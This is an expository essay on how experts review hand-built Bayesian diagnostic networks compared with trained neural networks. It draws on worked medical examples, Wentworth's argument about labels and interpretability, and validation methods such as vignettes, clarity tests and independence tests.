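# Hand-Specified Graphical Models and Neural Networks as Objects of Expert Review

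## What each kind of model gives an expert to read

A hand-specified graphical model is a diagram of named causes and effects, with probabilities attached, that people write down from their own knowledge of a subject. It is usually a Bayesian network, called a "belief network" in older papers. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, and a computer sets their numbers by fitting them to data, so nobody has assigned a meaning to any one unit. Either kind of model can take a patient's symptoms and return the probability of a disease, but a doctor who inspects their contents will find very different things. People who prefer the explicit, hand-specified kind have long argued that its mistakes are easier to catch. Doctors and statisticians have been building explicit diagnostic models since the 1960s, so we can now ask whether this has been true in practice.

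### Two diseases and one symptom

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram and a set of probabilities. A small example has three variables, each either present or absent: pneumonia, heart failure and breathlessness. Both diseases cause breathlessness, so the diagram has an arrow from each disease to breathlessness. In general, the arrows can form any pattern, provided that following them never leads back to the starting variable. A variable with no arrow pointing to it needs only a prior probability, which is its probability before the doctor has learned anything about the patient. In this example, the priors are 0.05 for pneumonia and 0.10 for heart failure (the figures are invented). A variable with arrows pointing to it needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probability under every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Breathlessness has two causes, so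 its table has four rows.

The arrows a builder leaves out mean as much as the ones the builder draws. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, describe missing links as judgements of irrelevance, which an expert can make before thinking about probabilities. The breathlessness network has no arrow between heart failure and pneumonia, so its builder is assuming that pneumonia is no more common among people with heart failure than among people without it. A cardiologist might well dispute this.

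Some missing arrows express a subtler claim, conditional independence, which means that learning about one thing doesn't change the probability of another once the doctor knows some third thing. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) uses a teaching example in which a cancer that has spread can cause a brain tumour or raise the level of calcium in the blood, and either of these can lead to coma. No arrow runs straight from the cancer to the coma, so if the doctor already knows the calcium level and whether there is a brain tumour, learning about the cancer should not change the probability of coma.

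An expert could fill in the four rows for breathlessness one at a time. That stops being practical quickly, because each further cause doubles the number of rows. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention QMR, a large network for general medicine, in which a single symptom can have up to 80 diseases pointing to it; a full table would need more than 10^24 rows. Builders often get round this with the noisy-OR rule. Each cause gets one number, its strength, which is the probability that it produces the effect by itself. One further number, the leak, covers every cause that the diagram omits. The rule assumes that the causes act independently, so the effect stays away only if each cause that is present fails to produce it and the leak fails too:

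probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of first cause present) × (1 − strength of second cause present) × …

Let pneumonia have strength 0.8, heart failure 0.7, and the leak 0.05. A patient with both diseases is then breathless with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.943. The probability of any complete combination is the product of one entry from each table. For instance, pneumonia without heart failure but with breathlessness has probability 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.81. The network implies the following for a million patients.

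| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Patients | Probability of breathlessness | Breathless patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5,000 | 0.943 | 4,715 |
| yes | no | 45,000 | 0.810 | 36,450 |
| no | yes | 95,000 | 0.715 | 67,925 |
| no | no | 855,000 | 0.050 | 42,750 |

Suppose a patient is breathless. Of the 151,840 breathless people in the table, 41,165 have pneumonia, so the patient's probability of pneumonia rises from 0.05 to about 0.27. This is the posterior probability, the probability of a disease after the doctor has entered the findings. If the doctor then learns that the patient has heart failure, only the first and third rows still apply. In those rows, 4,715 of the 72,640 breathless people have pneumonia, so the probability falls to about 0.065. It returns nearly to the original 0.05 because heart failure accounts for the breathlessness.

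This pattern, in which confirming one cause of a finding makes its other causes less likely, is called explaining away. It does not hold for every pair of causes. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) gives the condition. Two causes compete when the probability of the effect with both present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. Here 0.943 × 0.05 is about 0.05 and 0.81 × 0.715 is about 0.58, so explaining away is strong. The paper's counterexample is a fire, which needs both fuel and a spark. Smoke can have other origins, so someone who has seen smoke and then finds fuel may have more reason to believe there was a spark.

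An expert can dispute the noisy-OR rule itself. The rule has been compared directly with an expert's own figures at least once, in a 1980s network for root disease in apple trees that Henrion (2013) reports in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*. A plant pathologist had given separate probabilities for late-season growth under all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn. The noisy-OR rule nearly reproduced the eight from four numbers. For a tree with late pruning and a warm autumn, the expert had given 0.9 and the rule gave 0.91. For another symptom, loss of fine root hairs, the largest difference was 0.15. This comparison covers only one expert and one orchard problem, and a difference of 0.15 could matter in a hospital. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), a later paper on medical networks, concedes that causes probably interact in ways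 the rule leaves out, but treats it as a good approximation. Some tables do not fit the rule at all. In the teaching example from Coupé and colleagues, the probability of coma is 0.80 with a brain tumour, 0.80 with raised calcium, and 0.80 with both, where the noisy-OR rule would give about 0.96.

Experts can also easily confuse the questions "How often does pneumonia alone cause breathlessness?" and "How many patients with pneumonia and no heart failure are breathless?" The answer to the second already includes the leak, and Henrion gives a corrected formula for experts who answer that question. With a leak of 0.05 and a strength of 0.8, the two answers are nearly the same (0.80 and 0.81). With a leak of 0.5 and a strength of 0.6, they would be 0.6 and 0.8.

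### The same task in a neural network

A small neural network can give the same answers. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the patient is breathless and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the doctor has confirmed heart failure and 0 otherwise. The first unit multiplies these inputs by 3.56 and −1.68, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The second unit subtracts 4.55 to get z, then turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If the patient is breathless and the doctor knows nothing about the patient's heart, z is 3.56 − 4.55 = −0.99 and the probability is 0.27. If the patient is breathless and the doctor has confirmed heart failure, z is −2.67 and the probability is 0.065.

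A programmer would normally find those three numbers by training the network rather than choose them by hand. The programmer starts with random values, runs the network on past patients' records, and uses an algorithm to adjust each number slightly so that the output moves closer to the recorded diagnoses. With enough patients from the population in the table, the learned numbers could end up close to these three.

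A reviewer who opens this network sees 3.56, −1.68 and −4.55. The minus sign on the second number suggests that heart failure counts against pneumonia, and in a network this small a reader with patience could work out the rest. But no doctor could say whether 3.56 is right. The value is partly arbitrary, since every output would stay the same if the first two numbers were doubled and the second unit halved what it receives. Each number also mixes several medical facts together. If heart failure were twice as common at another hospital, 0.20 instead of 0.10, one entry in the Bayesian network would change, but in the neural network 3.56 would have to become 3.13 and −1.68 would have to become −1.24, even though nothing about how either disease causes breathlessness had changed. A chest physician can, by contrast, judge the 0.8 in the Bayesian network from experience, because it is a statement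 about patients.

The contrast is sharpest in small examples. Large neural networks have billions of numbers, but large Bayesian networks are also hard to read. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, which by then had more than 14,000 probabilities. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) describes a network of 448 variables and 908 arrows, mostly for liver and bile-duct disease. The team found the available software so unsuited to viewing it that they wrote their own program to display a part at a time. A drawing also does not explain why its builder drew it that way. According to Perkins, Tai and Marsh, in *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, the assumptions behind most Bayesian networks are often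 clear only to their developers. Much of the ease of reading may also come from the English words on the variables, since a doctor could check almost nothing in the breathlessness diagram if its variables were named X1, X2 and X3.

### Kinds of error and ways of looking for them

In expert review, someone who knows the subject matter, not the software, tries to find what is wrong with a model. In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (2013), Pitchforth and Mengersen, who were modelling passenger queues at Australian airports, list four places to look: the structure, the division of each variable into categories, the numbers, and the behaviour of the whole model. A slightly different list suits medical models, because the problems with what a variable stands for go well beyond the choice of categories.

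In a meaning error, a variable does not stand for what its label suggests. Suppose the builder took "heart failure" to mean a diagnosis confirmed by ultrasound, but the nurses who enter the data tick it for anyone with swollen ankles. The hospital is then using a table that is right for one group of patients on a different group.

A structure error is an arrow or variable that is missing, superfluous or wrong. The breathlessness network arguably lacks an arrow from pneumonia to heart failure, since pneumonia can cause a weak heart to fail. It also lacks variables for asthma and blood clots in the lung, which it represents only as part of the leak. An omitted variable is harder to notice than a wrong arrow because nothing in the diagram points to it. Henrion describes an omission that was found. The apple expert had drawn cold stress in the orchard and reports of cold stress in the region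 as separate effects of recorded cold spells. This implied that the two were independent given the recorded cold spells, but on reflection the expert decided that they were not. The missing variable turned out to be actual cold stress in the region. A question about independence exposed the omission, and the diagram made that question natural to ask.

A number error is a wrong probability in a table, such as a 0.7 that should be 0.9. A behaviour error is a wrong answer from a model whose parts each look acceptable. Suppose the example gains rapid breathing as a second symptom, with the same table as breathlessness. Each arrow makes sense and each number is defensible, but entering both symptoms raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.27 to 0.40, because the network treats two descriptions of much the same thing as separate evidence. Someone who traced the jump to its source would find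 a missing arrow between the two symptoms, so the fault could also be classed as a structure error. How it came to light matters most for the record of expert review, and reading alone might well have missed it.

The most obvious way to look for errors is to read the model. In *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, Mahoney and Laskey (2013) built networks for recognising military units and had their experts go back over the definitions, independence assumptions and probabilities together. This mattered because several experts had contributed and their definitions did not always match. A second way is to run cases. The reviewer writes a vignette, which is a short description of a case, such as a patient, then enters the findings and judges the model's answer. Henrion's pathologist wrote eight orchard scenarios, some easy and some with conflicting evidence. A disagreement between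 expert and model is only a possible error in the model. On several typical scenarios, the pathologist disagreed with the model about the value of spraying with fungicide, but decided that the model was right after going through its reasoning.

A reviewer can also ask the program for an explanation. Henrion and Druzdzel's program turns a network into sentences and short causal stories. For a man who is sneezing, it compares "cold and no cat" (0.47) with "no cold and a cat causing allergy" (0.48) and explains which details favour each. Mahoney and Laskey used a simpler method, a chart that ranks findings by how much each shifts a chosen variable. Their experts spotted inconsistencies in these charts, and the team changed the models to remove them.

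The remaining way is to state a property that the answers ought to have and let a computer check it. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest testing extreme conditions. With no passengers at the airport, for example, the model should be certain that nobody gets processed. In medicine, a common property to check is monotonicity, which means that adding a worse sign never lowers the probability of the disease. It needs careful wording, since confirming heart failure ought to lower the probability of pneumonia. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) presents SamIam, a program that takes an expert's constraint on the answers and looks for changes to the tables that would satisfy it. Suppose a doctor insists that breathlessness alone should not put the probability of pneumonia above 0.20. In the example network, either lowering the prior for pneumonia from 0.05 to about 0.034 or raising the leak from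 0.05 to about 0.11 would satisfy this constraint. Choosing between these changes takes medical knowledge, which the doctor can apply because both numbers have a medical meaning.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as the method of review. The usual check on an expert-built network is to ask its builders whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen observe that experts very rarely disagree with themselves, and recommend reserving a second group of experts, who had no part in building the network, to review it.

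### Why the evidence comes from medicine

Medicine has used explicit models for an unusually long time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues trace the simplest kind, in which one disease variable points to every symptom, to a 1961 program for congenital heart disease. A 1972 system of the same design, for acute abdominal pain, later went into use in several hospitals and on submarines. Physicians have been willing to take part in elicitation, the interviews in which builders obtain a model's arrows and probabilities. Many cases also end in a firm diagnosis, so people can check who was right. Builders of models of organised crime or of threats from invasive species, two fields that Pitchforth and Mengersen mention, often have no comparable outcome to check against.

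One example comes from Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London that takes newborn babies with heart defects from elsewhere. A junior doctor there has to make a preliminary diagnosis over the telephone. In a test on 400 cases, a step-by-step diagnostic algorithm was right 76 per cent of the time, the hospital's own doctor 64 per cent and the referring paediatrician 45 per cent. Spiegelhalter and colleagues then described a Bayesian network for part of the same problem, the babies who arrive blue from lack of oxygen. It had 20 variables and needed 230 numbers from an expert. After trying invented cases and inspecting the model, the team removed an arrow from the way oxygen shortage was distributed in the body to the oxygen level in the upper body. The arrow was medically unrealistic, and the expert's own probabilities showed no dependence between the two. The team also reversed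 an arrow between age and disease, and altered 13 of the 114 probability distributions so that the network gave sensible results for textbook cases.

Those corrections are only partly a success for the explicit model. The team adjusted the 13 distributions after running cases, which a reviewer can do with any model, including a neural network. The explicit model's advantage was that the team could see from its tables where to make the repair, once the cases had shown that one was needed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues credit both invented cases and scrutiny for exposing the superfluous arrow, so it is impossible to tell which one exposed it. The 76 per cent figure doesn't settle whether readability helps reviewers find faults, because a model can be accurate despite hidden faults or poor at diagnosis despite being easy to read.

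The question about the medical applications is therefore whether experts found errors because the model's structure was explicit, when they would have missed those errors or found them later from the inputs and outputs alone. This is narrower than asking whether explicit models worked. The best evidence would come from giving comparable groups of reviewers the same faulty model, one group with its diagram and tables and the other without, and counting the errors each group found. Without such a comparison, the most useful reports of an error are those that identify who noticed it and what that person was looking at.

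## Whether a labelled variable means what the reviewer thinks

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, disputes the common belief that causal diagrams are easy to understand and neural networks are not. He argues that much of a diagram's readability comes from its labels. If he is right, an expert who finds a diagram sensible may be approving little more than the words used as labels.

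### The argument from renaming

Wentworth starts from a textbook diagram. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs the sprinkler, rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Most people follow this at a glance, but the calculations never use the labels. The same code could model Wentworth's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, which both affect how well he sleeps, which in turn affects his work the next day. Replacing every label with a random string would not change the numbers the model returns.

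Wentworth then asks what it would take to understand the inside of a model. For a neural network, a typical success would be finding a unit that responds reliably to trees, so that researchers could treat it as a tree detector. This would connect something in the model to something in the world. Wentworth wants to hold the diagram to the same standard, by removing the labels and using what is left to work out what each variable stands for. He sees no reason to expect this to be easier for a causal diagram than for a neural network. Writing "tree" beside a variable doesn't help anyone confirm that it tracks trees. He even suggests that unlabelled units have an advantage, because nobody is tempted to think they know what the units mean.

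The worry is much older than today's neural networks. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticised the habits of AI researchers. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, one of the three mistakes it concentrates on is "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of a program will do. Some programs of the period recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott proposed renaming the second symbol G1073 and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this test in *Truly Part of You* and extends it to all the names at once. A reader then cannot tell whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers, and nothing in the program would let anyone restore the names. Yudkowsky calls symbols like HAPPINESS "suggestively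 named lisp tokens", after the programming language Lisp, and Wentworth uses almost the same phrase.

In McDermott's example, HAPPINESS had only a link to another name, whereas the variables in a Bayesian network such as the breathlessness one also have probabilities. If a typist swaps the labels "pneumonia" and "heart failure" in that network, the arithmetic still works, but the network now gives a breathless patient a 0.48 probability of pneumonia instead of 0.27. A chest physician who reads the tables will find a prior of 0.10 for pneumonia and 0.05 for heart failure, and can easily spot the swap if they know the local figures. Without labels there would be no such error to find, and one commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly objected that removing the labels does change the content, because a model of a known process becomes a model of an unknown one.

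A doctor might partly pass Wentworth's test. If a large diagnostic network kept its symptom names but lost its disease names, a doctor could probably recognise many of the diseases from the symptoms they cause. This only partly counts against Wentworth, because researchers identify a unit in a neural network in much the same way, by looking at which inputs make it respond.

### Who chose the meanings

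Several commenters thought Wentworth had made the wrong comparison. In their view, neural networks are hard to read because they are learned. Someone could in principle design a neural network by hand, choosing a meaning for every unit and setting the weights to match, and other people could then read it. Likewise, a Bayesian network would be hard to read if a computer had invented its variables. A person who labels a variable "rain" has usually also decided where its value comes from, such as a gauge on the roof, and a reviewer can ask about the gauge. Nobody makes such a decision for a unit whose role emerges in training.

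Wentworth pointed out that variables in hand-written programs also stop matching their names, and that many everyday bugs are of this kind. But he conceded that, among systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a computer has generated the system. Others replied that this concession contradicted the title of his essay, and that a human labelling mistake is easier to fix than a mismatch produced by an opaque process. He answered that the comparison has to be between models that do the same job, and that people could not write by hand an explicit model that did everything neural networks do.

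That answer is a good objection to replacing neural networks in general. It is much weaker against the medical systems, because people did write those by hand, and the Great Ormond Street network needed only 20 variables. For a model of that size, the commenters are right that it matters who chose the meanings, because a reviewer who doubts a label can ask the person who wrote it.

Another commenter argued that a Bayesian network restricts what a system can compute. Its answers come from a known procedure that combines the tables according to the rules of probability, while a neural network might be doing almost any calculation. Wentworth restated this objection in a stronger form. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some large diagram, they would have made a great deal of progress, even if the diagram itself was still obscure. Anyone who starts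 with a Bayesian network already knows that it works this way. He called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but added that the diagram without the inference procedure is a circuit much like a neural network.

Because of this restriction, a reviewer who sees the probability of pneumonia fall when heart failure is confirmed knows that the fall comes only from the tables. But the restriction doesn't help the reviewer detect mislabelled variables, because the procedure works just as well when the labels are wrong.

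Wentworth also agreed that a model is more interpretable when builders make each part for a job that people have defined than when they train the whole system at once for its final result. He considered this a difference of degree, and maintained that the central problem, matching the inside of the model to the world, is the same in both cases. One reviewer of the essay agreed with its main point but found the title too strong, and suggested saying that explicit systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

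A hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels is interpretable but unreliable, according to one commenter, because anyone who reads the rule can predict that it will fail in an autumn wood. Wentworth would not call it interpretable, because something that responds to green does not represent trees. They disagreed partly about what "interpretable" means, but the commenter had described how a reviewer can catch a mislabelled variable before it does any harm, by comparing its name with the rule that sets its value. The reviewer therefore needs the rule, or in a medical model the definition, as well as the name.

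### What counts as a definition

Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, use the clarity test to check whether a variable is well defined. Heckerman and Shachter (2013) credit the test to Ronald Howard in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. The model's builder imagines a clairvoyant who can see the past, present and future with certainty. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could say which state it is in without asking what the builder meant.

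They give their own example of a variable that fails, "cardiovascular status", from their diagram of decisions about smoking and diet. It could mean the patient's average blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, and it could refer to next year or the year after. The clairvoyant knows all these facts but still cannot give the variable's value. One possible repair is to define it as the average diameter of the patient's main coronary arteries, measured by angiography (an X-ray of the blood vessels) one year from now.

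"Breathlessness" in the example network is also ambiguous, since it could mean breathless at rest or after a flight of stairs, and today or at some time this week. A cardiologist and a chest physician might both approve the strength of 0.8 for pneumonia while thinking of different patients. Asking each of them to describe a patient who only just counts as breathless would probably reveal this difference, which the diagram does not show.

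A precise definition can create problems of its own. Few patients will have an angiogram in exactly a year, so the clear definition of "cardiovascular status" refers to something doctors seldom measure. Artery diameter also leaves out much of what a doctor means by the original phrase, such as whether the heart muscle pumps well. A model builder may have to choose between a variable that passes the clarity test and one that a busy nurse can fill in.

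The usual way of building a network does not force anyone to write definitions down either. *BARD* (2020) presents a method and a program for groups of analysts who build Bayesian networks together. The program asks them to describe each variable and its states, and to explain why they chose the variable, but they can leave all of this blank and still draw arrows and enter probabilities. A group can therefore finish a network in which the names are the only record of what the variables mean. A reviewer who comes to it later, as Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend, would have to guess the rest or find the original group.

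Some variables are ambiguous even when every word in their labels is clear. Researchers at Utrecht University found this in a network for classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. The infection can make a pregnant sow abort, so abortions are evidence for it. A vet could truthfully enter "no abortion" for a boar, but that would not be evidence against the disease, because boars cannot abort. The researchers added another value to the variables about reproduction to record whether the question applied to the animal, and chose the probabilities so that these variables affected the reasoning only for sows.

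The people who enter findings are often not the people who defined the variables. Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2009), in *Preventing knowledge transfer errors*, treat this as a distinct problem and examine probabilistic decision support systems from the user's side. The problem could grow if one network has to serve several groups, since a farmer, a vet and a government inspector might each read the same variable name differently. Van der Gaag and Tabachneck-Schijf (2009), in *Library-style Ontologies to Support Varying Model Views*, expected such multi-purpose models to be the next development in the field.

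### How differently doctors read the same terms

Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built the 1972 system for acute abdominal pain, which takes a patient's history and examination findings and returns probabilities for seven conditions. Hasman describes how they prepared it in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999). They first checked every item the system might use for observer variation, meaning the extent to which different doctors record different things. Clinicians interpreted some of the items quite differently, so the team dropped those, wrote accurate definitions for the rest, and gave doctors a structured form for recording them.

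Researchers now often report observer variation as kappa, which is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

*CT characteristics for predicting prognosis of gastric cancer with synchronous peritoneal metastasis* (2023), for instance, reports how far two radiologists agreed about signs that stomach cancer had spread to the lining of the abdomen. They looked for the same kind of sign on the same scans, but kappa ranged from 0.74 for the mesentery, the tissue that holds the bowel in place, to 0.21 for the lining around the liver. If each radiologist saw the sign in half the patients, they would have agreed on 87 per cent of patients for the mesentery and about 60 per cent for the liver region, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The disagreements partly cancelled out when the researchers added the regions together and sorted the totals into classes,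 for which kappa was 0.77. A model that used the liver region as a separate variable would not benefit from this cancellation.

Agreement can also depend on which patients the observers see. *Towards a better understanding of clinical disease activity scores in dogs* (2025) found that observers who scored dogs with chronic bowel disease agreed more often about mildly affected animals than about very sick ones. This is probably because a mildly affected dog gets a zero on many items, and a zero is easy to agree on. A team that checked its terms mainly on mild cases could therefore keep a term that observers disagree about in the patients who most need a diagnosis.

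Hasman reports that, despite the care taken at Leeds, clinicians at other hospitals interpreted the terms differently, which could make the system dangerous to use, and that they needed training before it worked well. Hospitals also differed in which patients other doctors referred to them, which changes how common each disease is among their patients. This causes an error in the numbers, which a hospital can correct by changing the priors. If its doctors read a term differently, the hospital needs either new probabilities for the local usage or doctors who will adopt the Leeds definition.

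In the breathlessness network, a reviewer could easily miss the error caused by nurses ticking "heart failure" for swollen ankles. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with heart failure have swollen ankles, as do 10 per cent of everyone else, whether or not they are breathless or have pneumonia. For a breathless patient whose "heart failure" box is ticked, the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.065, when the correct figure is about 0.11. Yet every arrow and number is right under the builder's definition, so a doctor who read the tables would approve them. Running vignettes would not reveal the error either, because a doctor who writes "heart failure" in a vignette means heart failure. To find it, someone would have to compare the network's answers with what patients turned out to have, or watch the nurses fill in the form.

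A neural network trained on that hospital's records would avoid this error, because it would learn what a tick means there and return about 0.11. The Leeds system had similar protection where it was built, since its probabilities came from records of real patients. Either model could lose that protection at a hospital where people used the box differently. People who build neural networks can also use the team's remedy of checking and defining the items on the form, since their inputs may be the same items. The Leeds work is therefore good evidence that meaning errors are common and that people can find them, but little evidence that a diagram helps.

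A diagram helps a reviewer more with variables that nobody enters on a form, such as the pattern of oxygen shortage in the Great Ormond Street network. The reviewer can ask the builder to define the label, then ask two specialists to apply the definition to the same babies and see whether they agree. With an unlabelled unit in a neural network, somebody first has to propose a meaning worth testing. But a label is no evidence that the specialists would agree. The items that the Leeds team dropped also had names, and the doctors who disagreed about them had presumably thought they knew what the names meant.

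## Checking the arrows

Once reviewers agree on what the variables mean, they can ask whether the arrows are right. An arrow from pneumonia to breathlessness is easy to question, because a doctor can see it and knows whether pneumonia makes people breathless. A missing arrow is much easier to overlook.

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, explain that an arrow means only that one variable's probabilities may depend on another. If they turn out not to, the expert can enter the same numbers in the table's rows, and the extra arrow adds some work but doesn't distort the answers. A missing arrow rules out the dependence, whatever numbers the expert enters.

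Missing arrows also far outnumber drawn ones. In the liver network that Pradhan and colleagues built, 908 pairs of variables have an arrow between them and 99,220 do not. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair, eight hours a day, would need about two days to check the pairs with arrows and about 207 days to check the pairs without.

### Reading independences off a diagram

A missing arrow usually represents an assumption that two variables are conditionally independent, and the reviewer can use a procedure called d-separation to find what the doctor has to know for that to hold. The reviewer lists every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each is blocked. If a path runs through a common cause or a variable that passes an influence along, knowing that variable blocks the path. If two arrows meet head to head at a variable, the path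 is blocked until the doctor learns the value of that variable or of one of its effects. The two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked.

In the cancer and coma example from Coupé and colleagues, no arrow joins the brain tumour to the raised calcium. One path between them runs through the cancer, their common cause, and is blocked once the doctor knows whether the patient has the cancer. The other runs through coma, where two arrows meet, and is blocked only while the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is in a coma. The diagram implies that the tumour and the calcium are unrelated among patients with the cancer, but that they can be related among comatose patients with the cancer, because of explaining away. A doctor who thinks of patients in intensive care when judging whether an arrow belongs between them could reject a correct diagram.

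*Graphical Analysis of Structural Causal Models* (Textor, van der Zander and Ankan, 2023) documents dagitty, a free program that derives a list of the testable independences in a whole diagram. A neural network that goes straight from findings to a diagnosis provides no such list, because it encodes no assumptions about how the findings relate to one another. This makes the diagram easier to review, because reviewers can ask a doctor about each item on the list or test it against data.

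### One disease or two

Heckerman and Nathwani describe an error that a reviewer could easily miss. Necrotizing lymphadenitis, a disease of the lymph nodes, has two subtypes. In the non-Kikuchi's subtype, pathologists always see necrosis (dead tissue) and sometimes see large numbers of plasma cells, a kind of immune cell. In the Kikuchi's subtype, they may not see necrosis, and they never see large numbers of plasma cells. Within each subtype, the two findings are independent.

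Suppose, using invented figures, that the subtypes are equally common, that plasma cells are abundant in 40 per cent of non-Kikuchi's cases, and that necrosis is present in half of Kikuchi's cases. A builder who treats the disease as a single condition will correctly set the probability of necrosis at 0.75 and of abundant plasma cells at 0.20. With no arrow between the findings, the model multiplies these probabilities, which gives the following results for 1,000 patients with the disease.

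| Necrosis | Abundant plasma cells | Non-Kikuchi's | Kikuchi's | Actual total | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 200 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| yes | no | 300 | 250 | 550 | 600 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| no | no | 0 | 250 | 250 | 200 |

Abundant plasma cells without necrosis should rule out necrotizing lymphadenitis, but the merged model assigns this combination a probability of 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 per cent, in cases of the disease. If an equally common disease produces the combination in 2 per cent of its cases, and no other disease is possible, the model gives necrotizing lymphadenitis a probability of 0.71 instead of zero.

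A pathologist who read the tables would approve both numbers, and the name of the disease is clear. The error is the product of the two subtypes' shares of patients and the differences between the subtypes on each finding, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05. If the subtypes differed on only one finding, merging them would cause no error in this calculation.

The builder could repair the model by adding an arrow between necrosis and plasma cells. But merging subtypes makes every two findings on which they differ dependent on each other, so ten such findings would need 45 arrows. Heckerman and Nathwani consider this impractical in most cases and prefer to split the disease. They split three diseases in the later version of Pathfinder, and attribute a better diagnosis in one test case to the subtypes. Someone could also find the error with a vignette, but only if they thought to try those two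 findings together.

### What data can and cannot correct

With enough patient records, reviewers can detect the error even if no expert thinks of the combination that reveals it. Among 100 patients with necrotizing lymphadenitis, the merged model predicts about five with abundant plasma cells and no necrosis. If the model were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.6 per cent, so finding none would be strong evidence against it. With only 20 patients, the chance would be 36 per cent, and the evidence would be weak. This is a serious limit in medicine, where experts are often most needed for rare diseases, which have few records.

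Measurements on a continuous scale need a slightly different test. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (2026) illustrates this with a diagram of what affects the length of operations. If the diagram implies that X and Y are independent given Z, the researchers predict Y from X and Z together and check whether the weight on X is close to zero, as it should be. Ankan, Wortel and Textor's *Testing Graphical Causal Models Using the R Package "dagitty"* (2021) is a guide to testing diagrams with this software.

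When a diagram implies many independences, some tests of them will fail by chance. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* (2026) based its diagram on known physiology and earlier studies, and an algorithm found 51 independences to test. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a completely correct diagram would fail two or three of those tests. In a very large dataset, a test can also fail because of a dependence too weak to matter.

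*Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2023) dealt with both problems by looking for violations that were large as well as unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers drew a diagram of memory loss and Alzheimer's disease from the scientific literature, with variables such as age, education, blood pressure and the size of the hippocampus. They tested it on records from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease, and added 13 arrows based on the test results and their own expertise. The literature review had evidently left a good deal out, but the 13 arrows can't all be counted as errors revealed by the data, because expert judgement also helped determine which ones to add. The revised diagram would also need testing on different patients, since the researchers had adjusted it to fit these ones.

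A failed test shows that the model is missing something, but doesn't identify what. If necrosis and plasma cells turned out to be related, a builder could not tell from the data alone whether to add an arrow or split the disease into two subtypes. A pathologist who recognised the subtypes could tell the builder which change to make.

Passing every test doesn't make a diagram right either, as *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (2022) points out. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (2024) explains that data usually fit several causal diagrams. The walking study gives the example of its first author, who believed as a child that fluttering leaves cause the wind. Records of wind and leaves would fit an arrow in either direction, so no independence test on those two variables could have corrected that belief. The direction hardly matters for a program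 that only turns findings into probabilities, because diagrams with the same independences can give the same answers, but it matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to know what a treatment would change.

### Drawing two diseases at a time

Pathfinder's builders had trouble getting the arrows from an expert. Their early versions assumed that all findings were independent given the disease, which was wrong. In some diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of immune cells) make it much more likely that the nearby sinuses, the channels that carry lymph, are partly or completely destroyed. In 1986 David Heckerman and the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, tried to draw the dependences directly and failed. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Heckerman describes asking whether, given any disease, seeing one finding would change the expert's belief about another.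 Nathwani sometimes answered that he had never thought about the two findings together, because each helped him distinguish diseases within a different group and he never confused diseases in one group with those in the other.

Heckerman responded by inventing similarity networks. The expert first draws a map of the diseases, joining those that pathologists are likely to confuse. For each joined pair, the expert draws a small diagram as if the patient must have one of those two diseases, leaving out any finding that doesn't help distinguish them. A program then merges the small diagrams, keeping every variable and arrow that appears in at least one of them.

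*Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) gives the example of two forms of Hodgkin's disease, mixed-cellularity and interfollicular. Of about 100 findings in the system, only three matter for telling them apart: the number of follicles, the state of the sinuses, and the state of the tissue outside both. Nathwani could judge how these three findings were related without thinking about the other 60 or so diseases.

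He finished the map in about 3 hours and the small diagrams in about 32 more. While listing the findings for each pair, he also came across several he had left out of the earlier version because he hadn't thought of them.

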